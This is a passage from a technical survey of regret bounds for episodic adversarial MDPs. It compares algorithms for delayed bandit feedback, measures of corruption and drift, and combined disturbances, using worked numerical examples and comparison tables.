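The delay term is large because the proof drops the visit probabilities that would normally weight the estimates. For 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and 100 million episodes whose costs all arrive 100 episodes late, this term is about 1.6 billion, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 1 billion. Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues leave open whether the standard estimator can achieve the optimal rate.

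### The delay-adapted estimator

Their third algorithm, Delayed UOB-REPS, changes the estimator instead. When the costs of episode k arrive, the learner sets

ĉ^k(s,a) = c^k(s,a) / ( max{ u^k(s,a), u^{k+d^k}(s,a) } + γ )

for each visited pair and zero for all others. The denominator contains the larger of two upper occupancy bounds, one for the policy that collected the costs and one for the policy in use when they arrive. The learner computes a bound for every visited pair anyway, and without delay the formula reduces to the standard one.

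In the example where the visit probability rises from 0.01 to 0.2, the adapted estimate is 1/0.2 = 5 instead of 100, if we ignore γ and assume that the upper bounds are exact. This reduces the noise term from 2,000 to 0.2 × 5² = 5 on a visit, and from 20 to 0.05 on average.

In return, the estimate is too low on average, at 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 when the true cost is 1. But the learner visited the pair with probability 0.01 when it incurred this cost, so the error adds only 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 to the regret bound. This is less than the change in the visit probability, 0.19, and the proof has to bound such changes anyway, so the bias adds no new kind of term. The estimate also can't be too high on average, so it doesn't overstate the best fixed policy's cost on average when the learner is compared with that policy.

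Dividing by the later probability alone would overestimate the cost whenever the visit probability falls. If it had instead fallen from 0.2 to 0.01, the learner would record 100 in one episode out of five, an average of 20 for a true cost of 1. Dividing by the larger of the two probabilities, it records 5 in those episodes, which averages to the true cost.

What remains is the movement of the occupancy measure during the delay. With full information, each arriving cost function moves it by at most about ηH. Under bandit feedback, the proof allows a movement of about η√(H³SA), which is √(HSA) times as far. Balancing the total movement against H/η turns this factor into its square root, so the regret is of order

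H²S√(AK) + (HSA)^(1/4)·H√D

with high probability. If the transitions are known, the first term falls to H√(SAK), the optimal rate without delay.

The lower bound for unknown transitions is H^(3/2)·√(SAK) + H√D. The first term of the upper bound is therefore larger by a factor of √(HS), the same gap as for UOB-REPS without delay. The upper bound's delay term is larger by a factor of (HSA)^(1/4), which is about 8.4 for 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions. This delay term is smaller than that of Delayed Hedge whenever there are fewer than HS actions.

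### Three assumptions

All three bounds assume that the learner knows K and D, that no delay exceeds √D, and that only the costs are late.

- To do without K and D, the learner can restart with larger guesses as the missing feedback accumulates, as in the previous section.
- To allow longer delays, it can skip all feedback that is more than √D episodes late. This costs at most H√D, which is within the existing bounds.
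- Late trajectories mainly make the estimated transitions less accurate. Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues expect the earlier techniques for full information, such as explicit exploration, to carry over.

### Adapting each state separately

Delayed UOB-REPS still solves an optimization problem over a polytope after every episode. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov (2023), in *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP*, avoid this with an algorithm called DAPO, which measures only how the action probabilities have changed:

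r^k(s,a) = π^k(a|s) / max{ π^k(a|s), π^{k+d^k}(a|s) }.

With known transitions, the learner does the following when the costs of episode k arrive.

1. For each visited pair, it adds up the costs from that step to the end of the episode. It divides the total by the probability of the visit plus γ, and multiplies the result by r^k(s,a). This is its estimate of the Q-value.
2. At each state, it computes an exploration bonus that includes the same ratio. The bonus is large where the learner rarely went.
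3. It works backwards through the episode to find the expected future bonus of every action.
4. It subtracts these bonuses from the estimated Q-values and updates every state by exponential weights.

Suppose the learner was in a state with probability 0.5 and took an action with probability 0.1, and the rest of the episode cost 3. The usual estimate is 3/0.05 = 60. If the action's probability has risen to 0.4 by the time the costs arrive, the ratio of the old probability to the new one is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which reduces the estimate to 15. A change in the probability of reaching the state doesn't matter, because the learner runs a separate copy of exponential weights in each state.

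DAPO also replaces the dilated bonuses of Luo and colleagues with an ordinary Q-function, which is easier to approximate in large problems. Each bonus is at most 3H, so the bonuses along a path add up to at most 3H². Values of this size add about ηH⁵(K+D) to the regret bound, which becomes H³√(K+D) after balancing with H/η. The full rates are

- H²√(SAK) + H³√(K+D) for known transitions, and
- H³S√(AK) + H³√D for unknown transitions.

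DAPO's delay term no longer depends on the number of states or actions. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov describe the bound as better than the one from Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues when delays are significant and S is much larger than H, which they consider the usual case. But the factor of H³ in DAPO's delay term is smaller than the earlier bound's (HSA)^(1/4)·H only if SA exceeds H⁷. With 10 steps and 5 actions, this requires more than 2 million states per step, and the first term of DAPO's bound is still larger by a factor of H.

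Policy optimization also had this factor without delay. Li and Tsuchiya name delayed feedback as one of several settings where it appears, but their proof that regularized Q-functions remove it covers only immediate feedback.

### Delays with function approximation

DAPO's ratio depends only on action probabilities, so the learner can also multiply other estimates by it. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov use this to extend the method to infinitely many states, assuming that every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features and that the learner has a simulator. Kulkarni and colleagues give the resulting regret rate as d^(5/4)·H³K^(3/4) + H²D^(3/4). This was the first sublinear bound for delayed feedback with function approximation. With 10 features and 10 steps, its first term falls below the largest possible regret only after about 10¹³ episodes.

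The ratio also works with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method for training neural networks. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov test this combination on tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used for robot control, and report better performance even with simple delays.

### Separating the cost of delay from the cost of bandit feedback

The lower bound for delayed bandit feedback comes from two unrelated difficulties: learning from visited costs without delay, and learning from delayed costs with full information. An analysis that multiplies their effects therefore gives too large a bound. *A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback* (van der Hoeven, Zierahn and colleagues, 2023) uses two comparisons to treat the two difficulties separately.

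The analysis first compares the learner with one that also knows the true costs of the episodes whose feedback is missing. The difference is the loss due to delay, which is about the same as with full information. The analysis then replaces the true missing costs with estimates. If the estimates are unbiased, this changes the result only by random errors, which partly cancel. For example, if 100 estimates are missing and their errors are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 10, their sum has a standard deviation of 100 rather than 1,000.

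This works only if the errors are uncorrelated. With known transitions they are, because feedback that hasn't arrived can't have influenced the policy used in another episode whose feedback is also missing. When transitions are unknown, the learner normally updates its confidence set immediately with each trajectory, so an episode can influence later policies before its costs arrive.

For known transitions, this analysis removes the factor (HSA)^(1/4). The algorithm is a version of FTRL with an additional logarithmic penalty, which keeps the occupancy measure from changing too much during a delay. Its expected regret is of order

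H√(SAK) + H√D,

ignoring logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with K. Both parts match the lower bound for known transitions. The method also gives optimal rates for combinatorial semi-bandits, where the learner chooses several options at once and sees the cost of each.

However, the extra penalty adds a term of 7 × 10⁵·H²S²A(1+d_max)² to the bound. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and a longest delay of 100 episodes, this term is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, so the bound is informative only after more than 10¹⁵ episodes.

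According to Kulkarni and colleagues, Zierahn and colleagues (2025) removed the same factor for unknown transitions. Their rate converts to H²S√(AK) + H√D, plus a term linear in the longest delay.

### Estimating visit probabilities from later episodes

In the bounds so far for unknown transitions, the leading term scales with the number of states S rather than √S, because the upper occupancy bound relies on data from earlier policies. Kulkarni and colleagues instead estimate visit probabilities from later episodes.

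If a learner kept its policy fixed and visited a pair with probability q, it would return to the pair after 1/q episodes on average, so the waiting time would be an estimate of 1/q, the number it needs to weight its costs. Because the policy actually keeps changing, the learner accepts only some later episodes, chosen so that they look as if it had still been playing the old policy. With delayed costs, the procedure is as follows.

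1. When the costs of episode k arrive, the learner starts a count for each pair it visited in that episode. It leaves out pairs whose visit probability may be below about ηH³.
2. It treats each episode κ that it processes afterwards as one attempt. It accepts the attempt with probability ½ times the product of π^k(a|s)/π^κ(a|s) along the path up to the pair's step.
3. For every attempt, accepted or not, it adds half of the cost that followed the original visit to that pair's total in the exponential weights.
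4. The count ends when an accepted episode visits the pair again.

Suppose the learner went left with probability 0.5 in episode k and with probability 0.4 in a later episode. It accepts the later episode with probability ½ × 0.5/0.4 = 0.625 if it went left and ½ × 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.417 if it went right. Each direction then makes up half of the accepted episodes, as under the policy from episode k. The learner doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because they are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio.

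Each attempt succeeds with probability q/2, so a count takes 2/q attempts on average. If q is 0.01 and the rest of the original episode cost 3, the learner adds 1.5 about 200 times, and the total averages 300, which is 3/0.01. Spreading the estimate over many episodes also keeps any single update small. For the pairs without an estimate, the learner uses a larger exploration bonus. It still uses a confidence set to compute the bonuses and decide which pairs to leave out, but the width of this set affects only a term that doesn't grow with K.

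This method delays the learner's information even when the environment doesn't. Kulkarni and colleagues use the theory of delayed feedback to show that this deliberate delay raises the regret only by powers of H, because the pairs that take longest to estimate are the ones the learner visits least.

With real delays, the learner must wait to use each trajectory until it processes that episode's costs. Otherwise, later policies would depend on the trajectory and the acceptance rule would fail. The learner also needs a smaller learning rate so that the old and new policies stay close for the whole delay.

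If the learner ignores feedback delayed by more than m episodes, η can be at most about 1/(H³m), which adds H⁴m to the regret. The other delay terms add up to at most H²D/m. Choosing m = √D/H makes both equal to H³√D. With high probability, the regret is then bounded by the rate from the previous section, H³√(SAK) + H³√D, plus a term of order H⁶S²A. For 10 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, that term is 50 billion, so the bound is informative only after more than 5 billion episodes.

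Kulkarni and colleagues also extend the method to linear MDPs, where it needs no simulator. The learner groups recent feature vectors into regions and estimates how often it visits each direction within a region. Its regret is of order d³H⁴√K + d^(3/2)·H³√D. This is the first bound with the optimal dependence on both K and D. With 10 features and 10 steps, the first term falls below the largest possible regret after about 10¹² episodes.

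### The best current rates

Dai and colleagues (2022) handle delays by adding random perturbations to past costs and following the policy that is best under the perturbed costs. This takes less computation than optimizing over occupancy measures. Kulkarni and colleagues list a rate for this method that converts to H²S√(AK) + H√(HSAD).

The table compares regret rates for unknown transitions and delayed cost feedback. The last two columns give the size of each term, in millions, for 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and 100 million episodes, with feedback from every episode arriving 100 episodes late. These columns omit constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with K or D. The largest possible regret in this example is 1,000 million.

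| Algorithm or work | Rate | K term | D term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed OPPO | HS√A·K^(2/3) + H²D^(2/3) | 482 | 464 |
| Delayed Hedge (inefficient) | H²S√(AK) + H^(3/2)·√(SD) | 224 | 32 |
| Delayed UOB-FTRL | H²S√(AK) + HSA√(HD) | 224 | 1,581 |
| Delay-adapted estimator | H²S√(AK) + (HSA)^(1/4)·H√D | 224 | 8.4 |
| Dai and colleagues | H²S√(AK) + H√(HSAD) | 224 | 71 |
| DAPO | H³S√(AK) + H³√D | 2,236 | 100 |
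| Zierahn and colleagues | H²S√(AK) + H√D | 224 | 1 |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | H³√(SAK) + H³√D | 224 | 100 |
| Lower bound | H^(3/2)·√(SAK) + H√D | 7 | 1 |

No algorithm has the best rate in every case. The bound from Zierahn and colleagues has the smallest delay term if the longest delay is moderate. The bound from Kulkarni and colleagues has the smallest K term when S exceeds H². In the example, S equals H², so their K term equals the best of the others, but with 10,000 states per step it would be a tenth of the others' best.

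### Random costs and delays

Delayed feedback does much less harm when the costs come from one fixed distribution. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021) study MDPs in which the delays are also drawn from a fixed distribution and do not depend on the costs.

*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the best known regret for bandits with random costs and arbitrary delays. With A actions and K rounds, this regret is a sum of terms of order (log K)/g, one for each inferior action with gap g, plus Aσ, where σ is the largest number of results missing at the same time. With adversarial costs, the optimal rate is √(AK) + √D, where D is the total delay. If there are 5 actions and every result arrives 100 rounds late, the delay adds about 500 to the regret for random costs, however long the run lasts. For adversarial costs, the added regret grows with the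 number of rounds and reaches about 100,000 after 100 million rounds.

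## The same disturbance measured in different ways

If the effects of two actions swap halfway through a run, the swap counts as one change of environment, a drift of about 1, or thousands of corrupted episodes, depending on the measure. Bounds based on corruption and on drift can therefore differ widely for the same run. They also compare the learner with different benchmarks, so the smaller bound isn't always the stronger guarantee.

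### Converting between the measures

L is again the number of stretches without a change, so a run contains L − 1 changes. An isolated corrupted episode causes two changes, one when the adversary replaces the nominal MDP and one when the nominal MDP returns. C corrupted episodes therefore cause at most 2C changes, and fewer if some are consecutive and identical, so Lykouris and colleagues describe their model as a special case of one with a limited number of switches.

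The conversion doesn't work in reverse. Wei and Luo point out that L can stay constant while the number of corrupted episodes, C, grows in proportion to K. For example, if the environment changes permanently after half the episodes, no fixed MDP matches more than half of them, so C is K/2.

Limiting the number of changes also limits the variation budget Δ. At each step, a change can move an expected reward by at most 1 and a set of transition probabilities by at most 2 in total absolute difference. Each change therefore adds at most 3H to Δ, and C corrupted episodes add at most 6HC. But a small Δ doesn't limit the number of changes. If one reward moves by 0.0001 from each episode to the next, 10,000 episodes contain 9,999 changes, and Δ is about 1.

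Now let C be a summed magnitude, the total distance between each episode's MDP and the best-fitting fixed MDP. If C and Δ use the same distance, then

Δ/2 ≤ C ≤ KΔ/2.

The left inequality holds because the distance between two consecutive MDPs is at most the sum of their distances from the fixed one, and each episode belongs to at most two consecutive pairs. For the right inequality, straight lines connecting the MDPs in order form a path of length Δ. The path's midpoint is also an MDP, and it lies within Δ/2 of every point on the path. Isolated corruptions reach the lower limit because each adds twice as much to Δ as to C, and a permanent change halfway through the episodes reaches the upper limit.

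The same total corruption can count differently depending on how it is spread across episodes. For linear MDPs, the efficient algorithm of Wei and colleagues has regret of order √K + C_r, where C_r is K times the root mean square of the corruption per episode. Suppose the total corruption is 50 over K = 10,000 episodes. Then C_r is 50 if every episode has a corruption of 0.005, but 707 if 50 episodes have a corruption of 1 each and the rest have none.

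One can also measure changes in the benchmark's policies instead of changes in the environment. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2024) describes this as the usual approach when rewards are adversarial. Suppose the cost of x in the two-step example falls slowly from 1 to 0 while the cost of y rises from 0 to 1. The costs change in every episode, but the best policy changes only once, when the costs cross.

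The total delay D is independent of all these measures. C and Δ are zero in a fixed environment even if all feedback arrives at the end of the run, and feedback can arrive immediately even if the environment changes after every episode.

### Five disturbances over 10,000 episodes

The two-step example can illustrate five kinds of disturbance. Normally, left leads to x with probability 0.8 and right leads to x with probability 0.2. The cost is 1 at x and 0 at y.

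- **Scattered corruption:** the effects of left and right swap in 50 isolated episodes.
- **Permanent change:** the effects swap after episode 5,000 and stay that way.
- **Slow drift:** the probability that left leads to x falls evenly from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run, while that of right rises from 0.2 to 0.8.
- **New costs:** an adversary chooses the costs anew for every episode, and the transitions stay fixed. The numbers below are for an adversary that alternates the costly state.
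- **Adversarial step:** an adversary chooses the transitions of the first step anew for every episode. The numbers below are for an adversary that swaps the effects in every second episode. They would be the same if further steps with fixed transitions followed.

| Case | Corrupted episodes | Summed magnitude | Changes | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered corruption | 50 | 60 | 100 | 120 |
| Permanent change | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1 | 1.2 |
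| Slow drift | 9,999 | 3,000 | 9,999 | 1.2 |
| New costs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Adversarial step | 5,000 | 6,000 | 9,999 | 12,000 |

The next table gives the rates for these cases without constants, logarithms or factors of S, A and H. Without H, the trivial bound HK becomes K, or 10,000. C is the summed magnitude, and C^p is the part due to the transitions. The columns use, in order, the results of Jin, Rouyer and colleagues; Wei and colleagues; Mao and colleagues; and Wei and Luo.

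| Case | √K + C^p (best fixed policy in the MDPs that occurred) | √K + C (best policy in the nominal MDP) | Δ^(1/3)·K^(2/3) (best policy for each episode) | √(LK) (best policy for each episode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered corruption | 160 | 160 | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| Permanent change | 6,100 | 6,100 | 490 | 140 |
| Slow drift | 3,100 | 3,100 | 490 | 10,000 |
| New costs | 100 | 5,100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
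| Adversarial step | 6,100 | 6,100 | 10,600 | 10,000 |

When corruption is scattered, all four rates are below the trivial bound, but the two for corruption are much lower. The drift bounds allow every change to lead to an entirely new MDP, while under scattered corruption the environment always returns to the old one. Wei and colleagues say that drift methods are suboptimal for corruption because of this greater generality.

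For a permanent change, the corruption rates are below 10,000 but don't guarantee that the average regret shrinks towards zero, because they amount to 0.61 per episode in this run and would still be about 0.6 in a much longer one. The drift rates do shrink relative to K, but the rate of 490 requires a learner that knows Δ, and the rate of 140 relies on MASTER, whose proof is disputed and whose tests can't trigger in so short a run.

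Slow drift has the same Δ as the permanent change, so the rate based on Δ is the same for both. The rate based on the number of changes becomes trivial under slow drift, because every small step counts as a change.

When the adversary chooses new costs for every episode, only static regret has a useful bound. UOB-REPS already achieves the rate of 100 because the transitions are fixed. When the adversary controls a transition step, none of the four rates is useful, but the algorithm of Schlisselberg and colleagues has a √K rate, again 100, if the learner knows which step is adversarial. This rate holds even against the best fixed policy with memory. If the learner doesn't know which step is adversarial, the rate is K^(2/3), or about 460.

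The omitted factors can change these conclusions. In this example H, S and A are all 2, and the largest possible regret is HK = 20,000. With the factors included, the bound for UOB-REPS is about 1,100 and the bound for a single adversarial step is about 2,300. For scattered corruption, the term H⁵S⁴A·(1 + C^p) in the bound of Jin, Rouyer and colleagues is about 62,000. This exceeds the largest possible regret, so their guarantee is uninformative for this run.

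### Why the rates can't be ranked directly

In the permanent-change case, suppose one learner always goes right, and another goes right for the first 5,000 episodes and left afterwards. If the nominal MDP is the one from the first half, their expected costs and regrets are as follows.

| Learner | Total cost | Static regret | Nominal regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
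| Right, then left | 2,000 | −3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

Every fixed policy has a total cost of 5,000 in this run. The learner that switches has a lower cost, so its static regret is negative. Its nominal regret is large because the nominal MDP assigns a high cost to going left, even in the second half. Its static and nominal regret differ by 6,000, the summed magnitude of the corruption.

Which learner did better depends on whether the change was real. If an attacker only falsified the observed transitions in the second half, going right remained the better action. The learner that always goes right would then have a true cost of 2,000, and the other learner would have a true cost of 5,000.

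Dynamic regret is never smaller than static regret, so the dynamic rate of 490 for the permanent change also applies to static regret and improves on the static rate of 6,100. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020), which studies adversarial rewards with fixed transitions, notes that the two regrets are equal when the same policy is best in every episode.

A bound on static regret doesn't limit dynamic regret in the same way. With new costs and K = 10,000, the static rate of √K is 100, but even a learner with zero static regret can have dynamic regret of 0.3K, or 3,000, as in the alternating example. A √K bound on static regret therefore isn't necessarily better than a K^(2/3) bound on dynamic regret. For this reason, Jin, Rouyer and colleagues regard the drift results as hard to compare with their own.

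Adding H for each corrupted episode turns a nominal guarantee into a dynamic one, as in the analysis of Lykouris and colleagues. For scattered corruption, this raises the rate from 160 to about 210, again ignoring factors of H. That is still far below the drift rates of 1,000 and 2,300, and all three rates are now measured against the same benchmark.

The measures also depend on how one describes randomness. In the earlier example, a coin toss decides whether x or y costs 1. If each toss is described as setting a new cost function, there are thousands of changes and every learner has a dynamic regret of 3,000. It is equally valid to say that x and y have random costs with a fixed mean of 0.5. C and Δ are then zero, and every learner has zero regret because every policy is optimal. The learner visits only one of the two states per episode, so its experience is the same under both descriptions.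 The regret differs because the dynamic benchmark uses the result of each toss in the first description but not in the second.

### Combined disturbances

Several of the MDP results combine two disturbances. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues allow both adversarial costs and corrupted transitions, and Schlisselberg and colleagues allow both adversarial costs and a few adversarial steps. The papers on delay usually allow adversarial costs too. The results below combine delay with drift or corruption in simpler problems.

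Delay and drift make each other worse, because a learner can't react to a change before the feedback showing it arrives. If all feedback is 100 episodes late in the permanent-change case, the learner keeps going right for at least 100 episodes after the swap and loses 0.6 in each, or at least 60 in total. Each further change of the same kind adds the same loss.

Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, study this combination in a setting where the learner picks a point in each round and the costs are convex functions. The feedback is the gradient of each cost function, and it may arrive arbitrarily late. They measure drift by the path length P, the total distance between consecutive points in the benchmark. Their basic method takes a gradient step whenever feedback arrives. Under mild assumptions, its dynamic regret over K rounds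 with an average delay of d is of order

√(dK)·(P + 1).

An improved version runs several copies with different learning rates and uses another algorithm to track the best one. This reduces the regret to

√(dK·(P + 1)).

For 10,000 rounds, an average delay of 10 and a path length of 9, the two rates are about 3,200 and 1,000. Delay and drift multiply inside the square root, whereas the delay bounds for static regret add a separate √D term.

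In principle, the result also applies to MDPs with fixed, known transitions and full-information feedback, because the expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure. P would then measure how far the benchmark's occupancy measures move.

The learner can react sooner if it sees part of the result immediately. In *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020), each action produces an immediate signal, and a reward that depends on the signal arrives later. Each action's signal probabilities can change a limited number of times, but the average reward for each signal stays fixed. The paper describes this as a simple episodic MDP. The two-step example has the same structure, with x and y as the signals. After the effects of left and right swap, the learner can see from its next few visits that right has started leading mostly to x. It knows from older feedback that x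 has a high cost, so it can switch to left without waiting for new costs.

*Non-stochastic Bandits With Evolving Observations* (2024) treats delay and corruption as cases of one feedback model for bandit problems. The learner receives a report of each cost, and later reports may revise it. A delayed cost is one whose correct value arrives late, while a corrupted cost arrives at once with a false value that is never corrected, which amounts to an infinite delay. The corruption budget is the largest error for any action in each round, summed over all rounds. The model also covers costs that arrive in several parts, some of which can be negative. A later report can therefore reduce an earlier one, as when a shop records a sale and then a refund.

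*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays and Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) combines delay and corruption. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two actions per round and learns only which one is preferred. "Post-serving context" is information that becomes available after the choice. With m features, an adversary who controls a total delay of D can force regret of order √(mD). If the delays are random with mean μ, the lower bound is of order mμ. For 10 features and 10,000 rounds, each with a delay of 100 rounds, these expressions are about 3,200 and 1,000. If the average delay stays the same, only the adversarial bound grows with the number of rounds.

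The paper has a separate lower bound for corruption, which uses a different hard instance. Together, the lower bounds show that a learner facing both delay and corruption can't avoid the larger of the two losses. They don't settle whether having both in the same instance can cause a loss greater than the sum of the two.

### What each analysis assumes

The table lists the main assumptions for MDPs. The last column leaves out S, A, H and the number of episodes, which most of the algorithms use to set their parameters.

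| Analysis | Costs or rewards | Transitions | When the choice happens | Limit | What the learner sees | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UOB-REPS | Adversary | Fixed, unknown | Before each episode, with knowledge of earlier ones | None | Its own path and costs | Nothing more |
| Schlisselberg and colleagues | Adversary | Adversary at Λ steps, fixed elsewhere | Separately for each episode | Λ steps per episode | Its own path and costs | The adversarial steps, or only their number for the K^(2/3) rate |
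| Lykouris and colleagues | Nominal, or adversary in corrupted episodes | Nominal, or adversary in corrupted episodes | Before each episode, with knowledge of the learner's randomized policy | C episodes | Its own path and rewards | Nothing more |
| Wei and colleagues | Nominal, with corruption | Nominal, with corruption | Before each episode, with knowledge of earlier ones | Summed magnitude C | Its own path and rewards | Nothing more |
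| Jin, Rouyer and colleagues | Adversary | Fixed, with corruption | Before the first episode, with knowledge of the algorithm | C^p, for transitions only | Its own path and costs | Nothing more, or C^p for the best-of-both-worlds bound |
| Mao and colleagues | Change between episodes | Change between episodes | Before the first episode | Δ | Its own path and rewards | Δ, or nothing more for Double-Restart Q-UCB |
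| Wei and Luo (disputed) | Change between episodes | Change between episodes | Before the first episode | L or Δ | Its own path and rewards | Nothing more |
| Lancewicki and colleagues, full information | Adversary, who also picks the delays | Fixed, unknown | Before the first episode | D | All costs late, its own path on time or late | D, or nothing more with restarts |
| Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues | Adversary, who also picks the delays | Fixed, unknown | Before the first episode | D | Its own costs late, its own path on time | D, or nothing more with restarts |
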